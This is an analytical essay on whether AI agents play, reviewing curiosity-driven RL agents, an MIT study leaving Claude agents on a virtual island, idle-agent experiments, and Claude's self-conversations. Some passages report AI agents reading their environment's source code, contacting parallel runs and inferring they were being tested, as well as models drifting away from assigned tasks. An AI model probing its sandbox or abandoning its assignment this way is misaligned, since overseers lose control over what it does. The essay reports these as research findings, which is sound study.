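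A six-legged robot mostly swayed or jumped on the spot. To get it to walk, the researchers adjusted the model of its body by hand, for example so that neighbouring legs on the same side would tend to move in opposite directions. The robot then went through several gaits, and changed gait after getting its front legs stuck. Because the researchers steered it towards walking, though not towards any particular gait, its earlier aimless jumping is the better example of undirected behaviour.

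Aguilera and Bedia (2017), in *Adaptation to criticality through organizational invariance in embodied agents*, also gave their agents no task. They adjusted each agent's network until the correlations between its units resembled those in a model magnet at its critical point, the boundary between order and disorder. One agent controlled a car too weak to drive straight up a hill, and another controlled a double pendulum. In both of these standard tests, an agent normally earns a reward for reaching the top. The tuned agents reached the top and moved in varied ways, while networks with random settings reached it in only 6.1 percent of trials with the car and 3.1 percent with the pendulum. When the researchers weakened all the connections, the car no longer reached the top, and when they strengthened them, it went rigidly from one peak to the other.

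Aguilera and Bedia offer an analogy with play, understood as a "rule-breaker" activity without concrete goals that disturbs a stable pattern of behaviour. The analogy is appealing because play is also neither rigid nor chaotic, but they do not test their agents against criteria for play. Varied movement without an assigned goal, such as that of a car rocking between two hills in different ways, is not enough to show play, because a leaf in the wind moves that way too.

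### When the partner also learns

The caregiver, the cat and the pet all followed fixed rules. A partner that learns can change its behaviour in response, as a playmate does.

One early case involves parts of a body rather than separate individuals. Martius, Der and Ay (2013), in *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors*, adjusted robots to increase their predictive information, which for successive sensor readings is

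I = H(Sₜ) − H(Sₜ|Sₜ₋₁)

The first term is high when readings vary, and the second is low when each reading follows predictably from the one before. A sensor that cycles through four values in a fixed order scores ln 4 − 0 = 1.39. A sensor that jumps among them at random scores zero, as does one stuck on one value. In a physically connected system with decentralised control, the parts began to cooperate spontaneously. In earlier experiments with a chain of robots, the predictive information from a single wheel was highest when the robots cooperated well enough for the chain to move around. The interaction clearly changed the behaviour, but in much the same way as the legs of one animal affect each other.

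Jaques and colleagues (2019), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for affecting what others did. The reward compares B's behaviour given what A actually did with B's average behaviour over everything A might have done:

r = Σ p(b|a) ln [ p(b|a) / p(b) ]

Suppose B goes left with probability 0.9 after A's move, but would have done so with probability 0.1 if A had made its other move, and A was equally likely to make either. B's average probability of going left is then 0.5, and A's reward is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.37. If B ignores A, the reward is zero. In one case, an agent learned to move when it was going after apples and to stand still otherwise, so the others could tell from its movements whether apples were nearby. The interaction therefore produced a new kind of signal, but the signal was about food, and the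 agents were also collecting external rewards. An agent can also influence others without playing, for example by bullying them.

Nisioti and colleagues (2023) studied agents that choose their own goals, in *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments*. Some goals need two agents, but two agents choosing independently from six equally likely goals would pick the same one only a sixth of the time. When the agents could exchange messages and learn to align their goals, they did about as well as agents whose goals a central program had matched. The interaction changed both which goals the agents pursued together and how well they learned. Agreeing on what to do next is an important part of playing together, but the researchers supplied the possible goals and rewarded the agents for reaching them.

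Asymmetric self-play looks even more like a children's game. In the version by Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2018), *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, one agent, Alice, does something in the environment, and the other, Bob, must repeat it or undo it. If Alice takes t(A) steps and Bob takes t(B), their rewards are

R(A) = k max(0, t(B) − t(A)) and R(B) = −k t(B)

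where k is a constant. With k = 0.1, a challenge that takes Alice 10 steps and Bob 25 earns Alice 1.5 and Bob −2.5. Once Bob can do it in 10 steps, Alice earns nothing and must think of something else. She does best with tasks that are quick for her and slow for Bob, which tends to keep them just beyond what he can do.

Bob changes Alice's behaviour, because she stops setting a challenge once he has mastered it. But the researchers introduced the method mainly to help Bob learn other tasks faster, and they chiefly measured learning speed. Alice and Bob also take turns controlling the same body, so the arrangement is perhaps closer to a child setting herself a dare than to two children playing. Alice's only reason to keep the challenges easy for Bob is that harder ones would take her more steps.

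More recent work weakens the case for treating order in a group as evidence of play. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) considers collective behaviour in populations of identical agents that move by random walks. It connects this behaviour to path entropy, the variety of futures open to an agent, but also notes that hard spheres with no cognition can arrange themselves into crystals. An orderly formation therefore doesn't show that agents are acting together as players do.

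### Does the reward make it work?

If a designer rewards surprise and an agent hits a ball all day, a sceptic will say that the designer has made hitting the ball rewarding, so the agent is earning its reward just as the hide-and-seek agents did by building forts.

One reply is that animal play is internally rewarded too. Bumblebees were more likely to choose a colour they had associated with finding balls, and Burghardt lists "rewarding" and "reinforcing" among the marks of play. If an internal reward were enough to turn play into work, the bees' behaviour with the balls would also count as work. This is a good reply, but how far it succeeds depends on whether the behaviour is supposed to serve an assigned goal, a self-set goal or a selected function.

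The sceptic's case is strongest when the agent's goal was assigned. Hitting the ball raises the agent's expected return under a reward its designer chose, whereas nobody assigned the bee a goal. But the reward doesn't mention balls or hitting, and the agent achieves nothing in the room that the designer wanted. The ball-hitting therefore seems instrumental to the reward but not to any outcome beyond it. The apple signals under the influence reward did serve a purpose beyond that reward, because they also helped the agents collect food, so they have a weaker claim to be play.

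Self-set goals rarely affect whether these agents' behaviour counts as play, because most of the agents have none. The virtual infant, for example, does not decide to hit the ball ten times. Agents that choose their own goals do act for the sake of those goals, but this does not rule out play, since a kitten trying to catch a string also acts for the sake of a goal.

Curious agents are much like animals when it comes to selected function. Designers add curiosity because it is useful. After training, a simple classifier recognised objects 28.5 percent of the time using what Haber and colleagues' curious agent had learned, compared with 12.3 percent using what the agent that acted at random had learned. As with the kitten, such a benefit doesn't rule out play.

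*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes a more radical answer, the maximum occupancy principle, which holds that animals eat in order to go on exploring. This reverses the usual view that curiosity evolved because it helped animals obtain rewards such as food. If the principle were true of animals, their play would serve no further reward. The simulations can't establish that it is, because the researchers built it in by defining the agents' return as the variety of their future paths.

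The objection does not apply to Der and Martius's robots, because they have no reward. But the lack of reward also makes it harder to say that they do anything for its own sake. Nothing in the learning rule makes crawling better than lying still, so their crawling is non-instrumental in roughly the same way as a pendulum's swing.

With language-model agents, the same objection applies to the prompt instead of the reward. Most of the island agents may have explored because a file called them curious. But removing the file, as Cloos and colleagues did for five agents, is much easier than retraining an agent without its reward. Their software also lets several agents share a world and chat, although they used it only for agents living alone.

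For agents that learn from rewards, the more telling experiment would be to put two curious learners in one room with a ball and no scripted routines. A partner that gives up and leaves provides no more surprises, so an agent that is ahead might learn to wait for it. A sceptic could still say that the agent waits because it gains from waiting, but the same may be true of a dog that holds back so that a smaller one will keep playing. The experiment would at least show whether restraint can arise without being rewarded directly.

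## Single language-model agents left without a task

A language-model agent collects no reward while it runs, so a sceptic has to explain its behaviour by its instructions, its notes and its model's training text. The island study by Cloos and colleagues at MIT offers the most material for this. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

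### The island and the instructions

The researchers left 13 copies of an agent called Eko on separate copies of the island for 30 hours each. Every copy ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 inside the company's coding assistant, Claude Code. An agent can walk, stop or jump, and pick up, place or throw an object. It receives only a text list of everything on the island, with each item's position, size and colour. The highest point, a column called the Spire, is too tall to reach by jumping. The researchers also planted a secret for the agents to find, which is that new cubes appear when the rock lands hard enough.

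The island resets every hour, which erases whatever an agent has built and leaves only its notes. Cloos and colleagues found that without these resets, an agent became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The 30 hours were 30 one-hour sessions, so an agent might not stay as active through a single 30-hour session.

The researchers gave the agents a character but no goal. The system prompt began "You are a being living in your world", and the persona file began "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." The same file encouraged strong opinions and allowed jokes and swearing. Whenever the model ended its turn, the controlling program replied with "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."

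The agents also had instructions for the two memory files. They had to log events without ever deleting an entry. In the general-knowledge file, they had to mark claims as verified or as hypotheses, note what would confirm or refute a hypothesis, and rewrite any belief that turned out to be wrong. Some of the most impressive behaviour on the island looks a lot like following these instructions.

### What the agents did

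The agents started from identical conditions but did very different things. Eight of the 13 reached the top of the Spire, the first in hour 2 and the last in hour 30. Four built a tower at least ten blocks high. Agent 9 spelled its name in cubes, used the ring as a basketball hoop, and spent the second half of its run laying out patterns and constellations on the ground.

Agent 12 recorded as "verified" that a jump lifted it by only about 0.02 metres, and added a warning not to waste time on climbing. The other 12 agents learned to climb by combining a jump with a move, but Agent 12 never got onto a platform. It drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat. Each time, it checked its list of past drawings and chose something new. The faulty measurement may partly explain why it kept drawing.

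Some agents also rested. After building a spiral galaxy, Agent 9 wrote that it was resting on its edge, then answered each prompt to continue with only a full stop. Agents had to reply to the loop but did not have to act, which makes it more plausible that they chose their other activities freely. However, the system prompt included advice not to waste time in an endless exchange with the loop, which was at least some encouragement to act.

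### Four signatures and a model judge

Cloos and colleagues argue that the agents' behaviour shows four signatures of play: self-created rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and activity pursued for its own sake. They had Claude Opus 5, a later Anthropic model, score transcripts for these signatures, with examples of ordinary human play as reference points.

| Signature in the rubric | Example from the island | Example worth 50 points | Example worth 100 points |
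|---|---|---|---|
| Self-imposed structure | Hopping around a ring of eight cubes without touching the ground | Requiring a ball to bounce three times before each shot at a target | Playing by a whole set of such rules, with a boundary, a line and restarts |
| Recurrence with variation | Agent 12's drawings | Returning to a melody once, at a new tempo and rhythm | Returning to it again and again in new versions |
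| Enacted symbolic interpretation | Standing as the hour hand on a clock made of blocks | Rowing a cardboard box with a stick | Acting out a whole space flight in the box |
| Flexible self-direction | Cancelling a juggling record | Widening the base of a tower that has become unstable | Turning a planned tower into a bridge, then into a branching structure |

The judge read three runs at a time, one each from Opus 4.7 and the smaller models Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, without knowing which was which. It read the first ten hours of each run, because the smaller models ran for only that long. It could use an agent's words to interpret what the agent did, but could award points only for movement or the handling of objects. Opus scored about five times as high as Haiku on every signature.

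These scores are sums over all the episodes the judge found, so they depend on both how playful an agent was and how much it did. Ten episodes scored at 60 points each add up to 600, while two scored at the maximum of 100 add up to 200. A fivefold difference could therefore mean that Opus agents started more activities than Haiku agents, and that each activity was no more playful.

The last row of the table has a more basic problem, because the paper's fourth signature is that agents pursue an activity for its own sake, but the rubric measures whether they change their plans along the way. A builder who widens the base of a wobbling tower would earn 50 points even if someone were paying for the tower. A high score in this row is good evidence that the agent adapts, but weak evidence about whether it has a further goal.

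Anthropic made both the judge and the agents. Because the scoring compared only Claude models, a general bias towards Anthropic's models wouldn't explain why Opus came first. A preference for writing like the judge's own could explain it, if the transcripts from Opus, the larger model, resemble that writing more closely. Human raters could check this, but the paper doesn't report using any.

The researchers also had a model compile a catalogue of play episodes from 23 runs. It contains 495 episodes from the 13 Opus agents (about 38 per run), 75 from five agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (15 per run), and 112 from five agents on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 (about 22 per run).

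The catalogue's criteria are looser in one respect, because a new self-set goal can count under the first signature even if the agent adopts no unnecessary rule. In the first entry, an agent tried for five hours, on and off, to climb the Spire by every method it could think of. Suits would hardly call this a game, because the agent gave up no efficient means of reaching the top, but it might still be play in Burghardt's broader sense.

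### A cancelled juggling record

Cloos and colleagues call Agent 10's juggling a stark example of activity pursued for its own sake. At the start of its 22nd hour, the agent's notes listed juggling two blocks as an unsolved challenge. In an earlier attempt, it had caught the first block and taken about 150 milliseconds to put it down, by which time the second had fallen past. The agent then wrote a program that rethrew each block immediately after catching it. The program reported ten successful cycles out of ten. The agent recorded the result, tried three blocks without success, and built a "Juggler's Monument" from the rock, the ring and five blocks.

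It then tried for 50 cycles, and the program reported 50 out of 50 in 2.4 seconds. A block thrown upwards at that speed takes about 2.6 seconds to come back, so 50 real cycles would have taken more than two minutes. The agent noticed the contradiction immediately. A block stays close enough to pick up for about 80 milliseconds after a throw, and the program had been grabbing the blocks within that time. Only the first cycle was real, and the earlier record of ten probably had the same fault.

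The agent cancelled the record and added a pause to give the blocks time to fly. With a pause of 1.4 seconds, it failed in the second cycle. With 2.4 seconds, it completed ten cycles in 30.7 seconds. It then added a log entry marking the earlier result as invalid and rewrote its juggling instructions to distinguish real catches from false ones.

The episode best fits the rubric's criterion of self-imposed structure. The agent decided that a catch counted only after a full flight, although nothing on the island enforced this and it had already set a record under the looser standard. The episode also shows flexible self-direction, because the agent withdrew a success and changed the conditions for achieving it. The evidence for recurrence is weaker, since a continuous series of attempts counts as one occasion under the rubric. Juggling involves no pretence, so only the monument could count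 as make-believe.

The episode also comes closer to Suits's lusory attitude than anything the hide-and-seek agents did. Those agents used the gaps they found in the physics, whereas Agent 10 found a gap that gave it a perfect score and refused to use it. Rejecting an easy method because it would spoil the achievement is a large part of accepting the rules of a game.

But ordinary programming could also explain this behaviour. A test that passes impossibly fast is a familiar warning sign in software, and a coding assistant should be good at spotting one. The agent's memory template also included an instruction to correct false beliefs at once. Even the final ten cycles fit this explanation, because programmers normally run a program again after fixing it. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by testing whether the agent still rejects an easy record when it has no faulty program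 to repair and no instruction to keep its notes accurate.

### Changing the prompt and the model

Cloos and colleagues saw no clear difference in the range of activities between agents with and without the persona file, even though a character who is curious and easily bored could be expected to explore. The system prompt for the five agents without the file only identified their workspace, stated that it would persist, and gave the command for looking up how to act in the world.

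This is decent evidence that the persona file isn't necessary for a wide range of activities, but it doesn't show how play-like those activities were. Neither the rubric scores nor the catalogue of episodes included these five runs. The comparison used a fixed list of activities, such as "tower" or "bowling", which an agent could do without inventing a rule or pretending anything. The agents also still had the memory templates, with instructions to record hypotheses and techniques, which gave them some reason to make discoveries.

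The runs on other companies' models show that the persona file isn't enough by itself either. The GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 agents had the same file and the full system prompt but did much less. Only one of the five GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents recorded laying a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents also spent more of their time resting or working on their files than the Claude agents did.

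The model therefore seems to matter more than the persona, but each model ran inside its own company's coding assistant, so the assistant's tools and built-in prompt changed along with the model. Each of the other models also had only five runs, so one or two unusual runs could affect the result.

### What the agents learned

To find out whether the agents had learned anything in the 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues gave them four tasks on a fresh island, with an hour for each. They compared these agents with 13 others whose memory files contained only the templates. All the agents used the same model, so only their notes differed.

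| Task | 13 agents with 30 hours' experience | 13 agents with none |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | Eight built more than two, and the best built 16 | Two built more than two, and the best built 6 |
| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | Three failed | More than half failed |
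| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores, but two agents managed only four blocks | Similar scores, all above four blocks |

The researchers then edited the notes of three experienced agents and tested each version five times on every task. The island starts with 12 cubes, enough for two five-block towers. To build a third, an agent must throw the rock to produce more cubes. When the researchers erased every mention of this trick from Agent 2's notes, it built an average of two towers instead of six, and its other scores did not change.

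Notes could also do harm. Agent 7 had recorded that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. After the researchers removed this false belief, it built taller towers.

The third edit concerned a technique that the researchers hadn't known about. Six agents discovered that a block flies higher if they throw it while jumping. In the island's code, the velocity of a thrown object is

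v = sd + 6u + 0.35b

Here s is the speed of the throw, up to 10 metres per second, d is its direction, u points straight up, and b is the velocity of the agent's body. An agent that stands still and throws a block straight up at full speed launches it at 16 metres per second. The same throw launches the block at 19.5 metres per second if the agent is rising at 10, and at 12.5 if the agent is falling at 10. GPT-5.5 added the last term without being asked when it wrote the island's code.

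Agent 1 worked this out by experiment. A throw from a standing position reached 19.55 units. A throw during a jump reached 32.24, about six units higher than the agent had predicted. The agent suspected that the block inherited the speed of the agent's body, so a throw on the way down should not go as high. It tried one, and the block peaked at 16.27. Agent 1 took 19 minutes to get a block onto the Spire without its notes on the technique, compared with one minute when it had them.

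### Was it play?

The edits leave little doubt that the agents' notes caused their better scores, but they don't show that play produced the notes. The comparison group had no experience, and no group spent 30 hours practising under instruction. If agents told to find out how the island works did just as well, the freedom to play would have added nothing to what they learned.

One agent from the comparison group discovered that throwing the rock produced cubes during its hour of building towers. It had used its 12 cubes for two towers, declared the goal met, and gone to look at things it hadn't tried yet. It saw a new cube near the rock, so it threw the rock again, collected the cubes and built at least three more towers. Curiosity clearly helped, but the agent needed only a few minutes of exploring, and it had an assigned goal throughout.

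Nathan Cloos gives the researchers' answer in *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*, a Czech television report by ČT24. He regards the improved scores as causal evidence that the behaviour resembles human and animal play more than superficially, because it shares some of the same mechanisms. This argument would be strong if the agents learned most from the activities that look most like play. Agent 12 suggests otherwise, since it spent most of its run drawing and never learned to climb. Agent 1 learned a great deal from its throws, but they look more like physics experiments than play.

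Some of the disagreement comes from how people define play. Daniela Rus, another of the study's authors, describes it as behaviour that seeks novelty and satisfies curiosity, according to 24tv.ua's Ukrainian news report *ШІ лишили на віртуальному острові без завдань і правил*. *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (Wright, 2026) calls play a kind of informal investigation into how one's surroundings work. These definitions remove the objection by counting exploration as play, but they don't distinguish a bee that keeps rolling a familiar ball from one that is inspecting a new flower.

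The better candidates for play are activities from which an agent had little to learn. Near the end of one session, Agent 1 noticed 25 blocks scattered across a plain after its rock throws and called them an "accidental stone forest". It wrote that the next reset would erase them, walked a route through them, threw one stone into the air and said goodbye. The walk improved no technique and produced nothing lasting. Exploration is a poor explanation for this behaviour, though an agent writing a reflective story about itself might well write such an ending.

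The four signatures also leave out parts of Burghardt's definition. He requires that the behaviour not be fully functional in its context and that the animal be free from hunger and serious stress. The agents on the island have no needs and face no threats, so everything they do meets both criteria, including repeating an action in a stuck loop. The study therefore can't show whether agents would stop play-like behaviour when they had something more urgent to do, as animals do. Burghardt also requires that play differ from the serious version of the same behaviour, which the signatures don't directly cover. Make-believe comes closest, but a tower built in play may look the same as one built seriously.

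Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that the results impressed her but that she wanted more evidence about the cognitive processes behind the behaviour. UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks* reports her view that the models may be playing, but that the paper doesn't establish it. Cloos and colleagues partly agree, since they describe their account as behavioural and don't claim to have identified the mechanism. Yiu's objection is weaker against the claim that the behaviour is play-like, which can be judged by observable criteria. The transcripts contain good evidence of make-believe and varied repetition, but much weaker evidence that the agents act for no further goal.

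### Agents without a world

Agents left without a task take up quite different activities. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. The agents had a store of memories and a way to message a human operator, but no body or surroundings. At the end of each cycle, each agent wrote a note that became its input for the next.

The prompt included the words "You have no external task and can do what you want", and its general instructions ended with "Enjoy!" The agent was also described as designed for continuous exploration and told to choose what to explore, so it was still asked to explore something even though no topic was assigned.

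Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In systematic production, agents set themselves projects and carried them out. In methodological self-inquiry, they ran experiments on themselves, and in recursive conceptualisation, they philosophised about their own nature.

| Model | Systematic production | Methodological self-inquiry | Recursive conceptualisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
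| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All runs | 7 | 4 | 7 |

One o3 agent spent its ten cycles on an algorithm inspired by ants. It invented a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes, worked out the mathematics, wrote a simulation it could not run, and found four bugs by reading the code. A Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator. It started by reading its notes instead, and called the failed prediction an exciting discovery.

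Szeider wasn't looking for play, and none of his patterns corresponds to it. The ant project has a self-set goal and gets steadily closer to a finished product, so it looks more like unassigned work. The best candidate is perhaps a Grok agent that investigated creativity by imposing constraints on itself, since self-imposed rules are also the first signature on the island.

The differences between models are large but may be less stable than they look. Szeider ran each model only three times, at sampling temperatures between 0 and 0.2, where a model nearly always picks its most likely next word. Some of the consistency across a model's runs may reflect that setting, although Grok, at a temperature of 0, produced all three patterns.

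The operator may also have influenced the results. Sonnet, Opus and Gemini agents sent the operator the most messages, averaging between 5.3 and 8.3 per run, and they account for nine of the 11 runs in which an agent studied itself. The Gemini agent that tested its own predictions had first asked the operator about its purpose. The operator replied that the aim was to observe what emerges when an agent is free to investigate whatever interests it, which may have encouraged the agent to study itself.

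Szeider's runs also show how much ratings can depend on the choice of judge. He had all six models rate how much experience each run suggested, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the same run could receive anything from 1 to 9. This question was harder than the island judge's, but the spread is a reason not to rely on a single model's rating.

A much smaller model produced duller results. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave file-reading and file-writing tools to an agent running on Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion weights. They told it to be curious and to invent its own tasks. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, checkers for leap years, prime numbers and palindromes, and several programs for recognising square numbers. The researchers point out that such exercises are common in language models' training text.

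The agent also often set itself the same task again in the next run if it had failed to record finishing it. Nachkov and colleagues got the greatest variety when they encouraged the agent to store each task with its actions and their outcome. Memory is also relevant to the island, where agents had carefully designed memory files and could check what they had already built. Someone who sees an agent return to an activity, or vary it, should therefore check its notes before concluding anything about its inclinations.

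Nachkov and colleagues built instructions to invent tasks into their agent's routine, which evidently wasn't enough to produce anything play-like. The island agents received no such instructions, but they had a far more capable model and a world full of objects they could throw. No experiment has yet separated the effects of these two advantages.

### Role-play learned from human text

Szeider considers training on human-written text the most plausible explanation for his agents' behaviour, and the same explanation could apply to the island agents. A language model learns to continue text, and the island scaffold gives it a familiar opening, in which a curious being wakes up alone on an island. Many human stories start this way. ČT24 compares the agents to Robinson Crusoe, and a model trained on such stories could easily reproduce their patterns.

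Several of the agents' ideas have a long history in human culture, and nothing on the island suggested them. 24tv.ua describes how Agent 2 lost the rock, the ring and a cube in the ocean, built a diamond-shaped memorial, visited each of its points and stood still in the centre. It later built a temple with an obelisk and an altar. When it accidentally fell into the ocean and reappeared, it interpreted this as the end of a pilgrimage. Agent 3 announced that it was building Stonehenge. When its next tower collapsed, it left the rubble as a work of art and named it "Hubris".

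According to *Media Monitor*, Antonio Norelli, another of the researchers, told MIT Technology Review that the field was missing a machine that can learn without being given demonstrations or rewards. The agents did learn about the island this way, but they already knew about games and memorials from training on human-written text, which is a vast supply of demonstrations.

Cloos and colleagues reply that replaying memorised examples can't explain everything, because the world was new to the agents and what they learned there improved their later scores. This argument works against the simplest form of the objection. A model could not have memorised the coordinates for climbing the Spire or the way to "wear" the ring in that world. Agent 9 wore it by placing the ring where fallen agents reappear, stepping off the edge of the island and returning inside the ring.

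The unfamiliarity of the world is much weaker evidence against the suggestion that the agents were playing a part. An agent can work out for itself how to throw a block while following a human script about what a lonely, curious character would do with one. The agents' methods were often new, but bowling, basketball and mourning a lost ring are familiar human activities.

Removing the persona file apparently did not reduce the range of activities, which suggests that role-play did not depend entirely on the file. The character might come from the model's own training. OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins after the prompt for the Nerdy personality was gone, and Claude may similarly have a habit of writing as a curious explorer. A character learned in training would fit the large differences between models that received the same file.

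Role-play and play are also compatible. Caillois calls taking on a role mimicry, and it counts as play as long as the players know they are pretending. Agent 9 called a block pattern the night sky but still handled the cubes correctly as cubes, so it kept the pretence separate from the facts it needed. That meets the behavioural requirement for make-believe. It doesn't show whether the agent was playing or only writing about a character who was, and it isn't obvious that any behaviour could show this for a system that acts by producing text.

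An experimenter could still test how much the persona matters by rewriting it. If agents described as dutiful and easily satisfied kept inventing games, the persona would be a poor explanation for the behaviour. If they stayed idle instead, most of the island's play-like behaviour would depend on the character the researchers wrote.

### Self-direction and instructions

Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that the quality they value most in play, an agent choosing its own activities, may also make the agent less inclined to follow instructions and so harder for people to control. Cloos told ČT24 that the agents can explore when people let them and can also follow instructions exactly. The later tasks partly support him, because agents that had done as they pleased for 30 hours then built towers on request. But the researchers did not measure whether the free time had made the agents less obedient,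 and they gave no instruction that conflicted with something an agent was already doing.

In early trials, before the researchers isolated each agent, some agents read the source code of their environment. Others found parallel runs and started interacting with them. Some worked out from the surrounding folders that they were part of an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing. The agents had no explicit goal to violate, but this behaviour went well beyond playing with blocks. Cloos and colleagues conclude that self-directed agents need extra monitoring and a closed environment to play in, and that an agent controlling a moving car or a factory robot should not improvise.

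## Language-model agents placed together in experiments

The island agents had no one to play with. The simplest way to give a language-model agent a partner is to connect two copies of the same model and let them write to each other. They have no bodies and no objects to handle, so any play-like behaviour has to occur in their conversation.

### Two copies of Claude and no topic

Anthropic ran conversations of this kind before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and described them in the model's system card, a document that reports the company's tests of a new model. It ran them to investigate whether the model might have welfare of its own, not to study play. Opening prompts such as "You have complete freedom" let the two copies do anything, without suggesting what.

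When Anthropic had copies of a model hold open-ended conversations with each other, 90 to 100 percent of the conversations soon turned to consciousness and the nature of the copies' own existence. The copies then thanked each other more and more effusively. By turn 30, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, rows of emoji or stretches of blank space. Anthropic counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns each, and found that "consciousness" appeared about 96 times in the average conversation and "dance" 60 times. Anthropic calls the end point a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations drift towards from different starting points. The company did not intentionally train the model to reach it.

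*‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, a forum post, puts the share of conversations that end this way at about 100 percent. Anthropic gives a figure that high only for the philosophical opening, and says that "most" conversations included the cosmic themes. Even so, the conversations varied far less than the island agents had. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who set up the experiments recalls sorting the transcripts by topic and mood and finding that basically all of them had gone through the same stages.

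In the 200 conversations for which Anthropic counted emojis, the spiral emoji appeared in 16.5 percent of them and 15 times per conversation on average, or about 3,000 times in total. One conversation contained 2,725 of those spirals, roughly 91 percent. The other 199 averaged between one and two each.

Later Claude models drifted towards other topics. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a larger version of the test, with seven models and 200 conversations for each. Consciousness was the most common topic for Sonnet 4 (about 72 percent of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35 percent). For Opus 4.6 it was performativity (46 percent), which presumably refers to whether the copies meant what they wrote or were only performing. For Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself (50 percent). The figure for Opus 4 is much lower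 than in the first system card, probably because the later count includes only one main topic per conversation.

When two language models are left to talk, the topic they drift towards depends on the model, so the set-up alone cannot explain the drift. Training must explain a good part of it.

### Play, imitation or a conversation with no exit

Some of this does look like play. The copies had no assigned goal, and it is hard to see what they could have gained from the exchange. In one conversation, a copy wrote "silence" in brackets and the other answered with "perfect stillness", also in brackets. A model in such a loop has to send something on every turn, so it can't be silent. The first copy pretended to be, and the second joined in, much as children do when they agree that the carpet is the sea.

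In another version of the test, however, Anthropic let the copies end the conversation at any time, and they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically finished before the spiritual language, the emoji and the silences began. The part that looks most like a shared ritual therefore appeared mainly when the copies could not leave. Writing "silence" may have been the closest they could get to ending the conversation, much like the full stops that resting island agents sent. Burghardt's second criterion requires play to be spontaneous or voluntary, so a ritual that mostly disappears when participants can leave is a poor candidate.

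The drift also occurs when Claude has been assigned something to do. Anthropic runs automated tests in which another program gives Claude a task or a role, sometimes a harmful one, to see how it behaves. In about 13 percent of these tests, the model reached the same blissful state within 50 turns. In one, Claude began by outlining a criminal network that used cryptocurrency laundering and dead drops, and ended by writing verses about a gateless gate. Animals usually stop playing when something more urgent comes up, whereas in these tests the model drifted away from its assigned goal.

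Mutual imitation explains the middle of these conversations quite well. Each copy answers the other's last message in a similar tone. If, for illustration, every reply were 10 percent warmer than the message before it, the warmth would roughly double after seven replies (1.1⁷ = 1.95) and be more than 17 times as great after 30 (1.1³⁰ = 17.4). The last reply would seem very odd next to the first, even though no reply seemed odd next to the one before it. An experimenter could test this by replacing one copy with a partner that answers every compliment flatly. If the other copy then stays calm, the escalation came from the two copies responding to each other.

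Imitation doesn't explain the choice of subject. Szeider's Claude Opus 4.1 agents philosophised about their own nature in all three of their runs with no second agent to talk to, so Claude models of that generation hardly needed a partner to take up the subject. This is only a rough comparison, because his prompts were different. The thanks, however, did require another agent.

The final stage often looks like a collapse into repetition. Burghardt excludes nearly unvarying repetition from play, and a message of rows of spirals hardly varies. If the copies had been playing with the symbols, they might have combined them in new ways, answered one pattern with another, or set a rule for the next reply. Some exchanges may contain such moves, but counts of words and emoji would not show them.

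The copies also sometimes wrote fiction together. Anthropic lists this among the common themes but doesn't say how often it happened. These stories are a better candidate for play than the bliss, because making up a story with a partner involves pretence and each contribution depends on the last. To judge whether the stories were play, a researcher would want to know whether the copies still wrote them when they could end the conversation, and whether one copy ever broke a premise the other had set up and had to repair it.

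Two other observations from the system card are weak evidence of play. Anthropic had another Claude model describe groups of conversations in which Claude had expressed happiness to early users. That model called the exchanges in one group, about consciousness, "playful" and "high-energy", but those words describe the tone of the writing. Anthropic also showed Claude the transcripts of its conversations with itself, and Claude described them as joyous states, assuming it had any experience at all. Claude was interpreting a text, and its interpretation doesn't establish that either copy enjoyed anything.

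### A party and a religion

Researchers have also put language-model agents into simulated towns, where they can move around and meet. The best-known of these experiments is Generative Agents, which Park and colleagues at Stanford published in 2023. The simulation covered two days and had 25 characters with supplied personalities, who held a Valentine's Day party. Tom's Guide mentions the party in *A company gave 1,000 AI agents access to Minecraft*, an article on a later project.

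The researchers started one agent off with the wish to throw the party. The other agents then passed on invitations and turned up at the right time. This took real coordination, and nobody scripted the individual conversations. It shows that agents can organise a party once one of them wants to, but not that a town of such agents would ever think of having one. Cloos and colleagues make a similar point about the whole simulation when they describe its routines and social life as growing out of seeded identities and memories.

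The later project moved the idea to Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials, build with blocks and survive monster attacks at night. *Project Sid* (2024) describes large simulations in which agents took on specialised roles, followed and changed collective rules, and passed on culture and religion. A company then known as Altera ran the simulations, one of which had 1,000 agents. BBC Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village* reports that the company wanted to know whether such agents could eventually become obedient workers for people.

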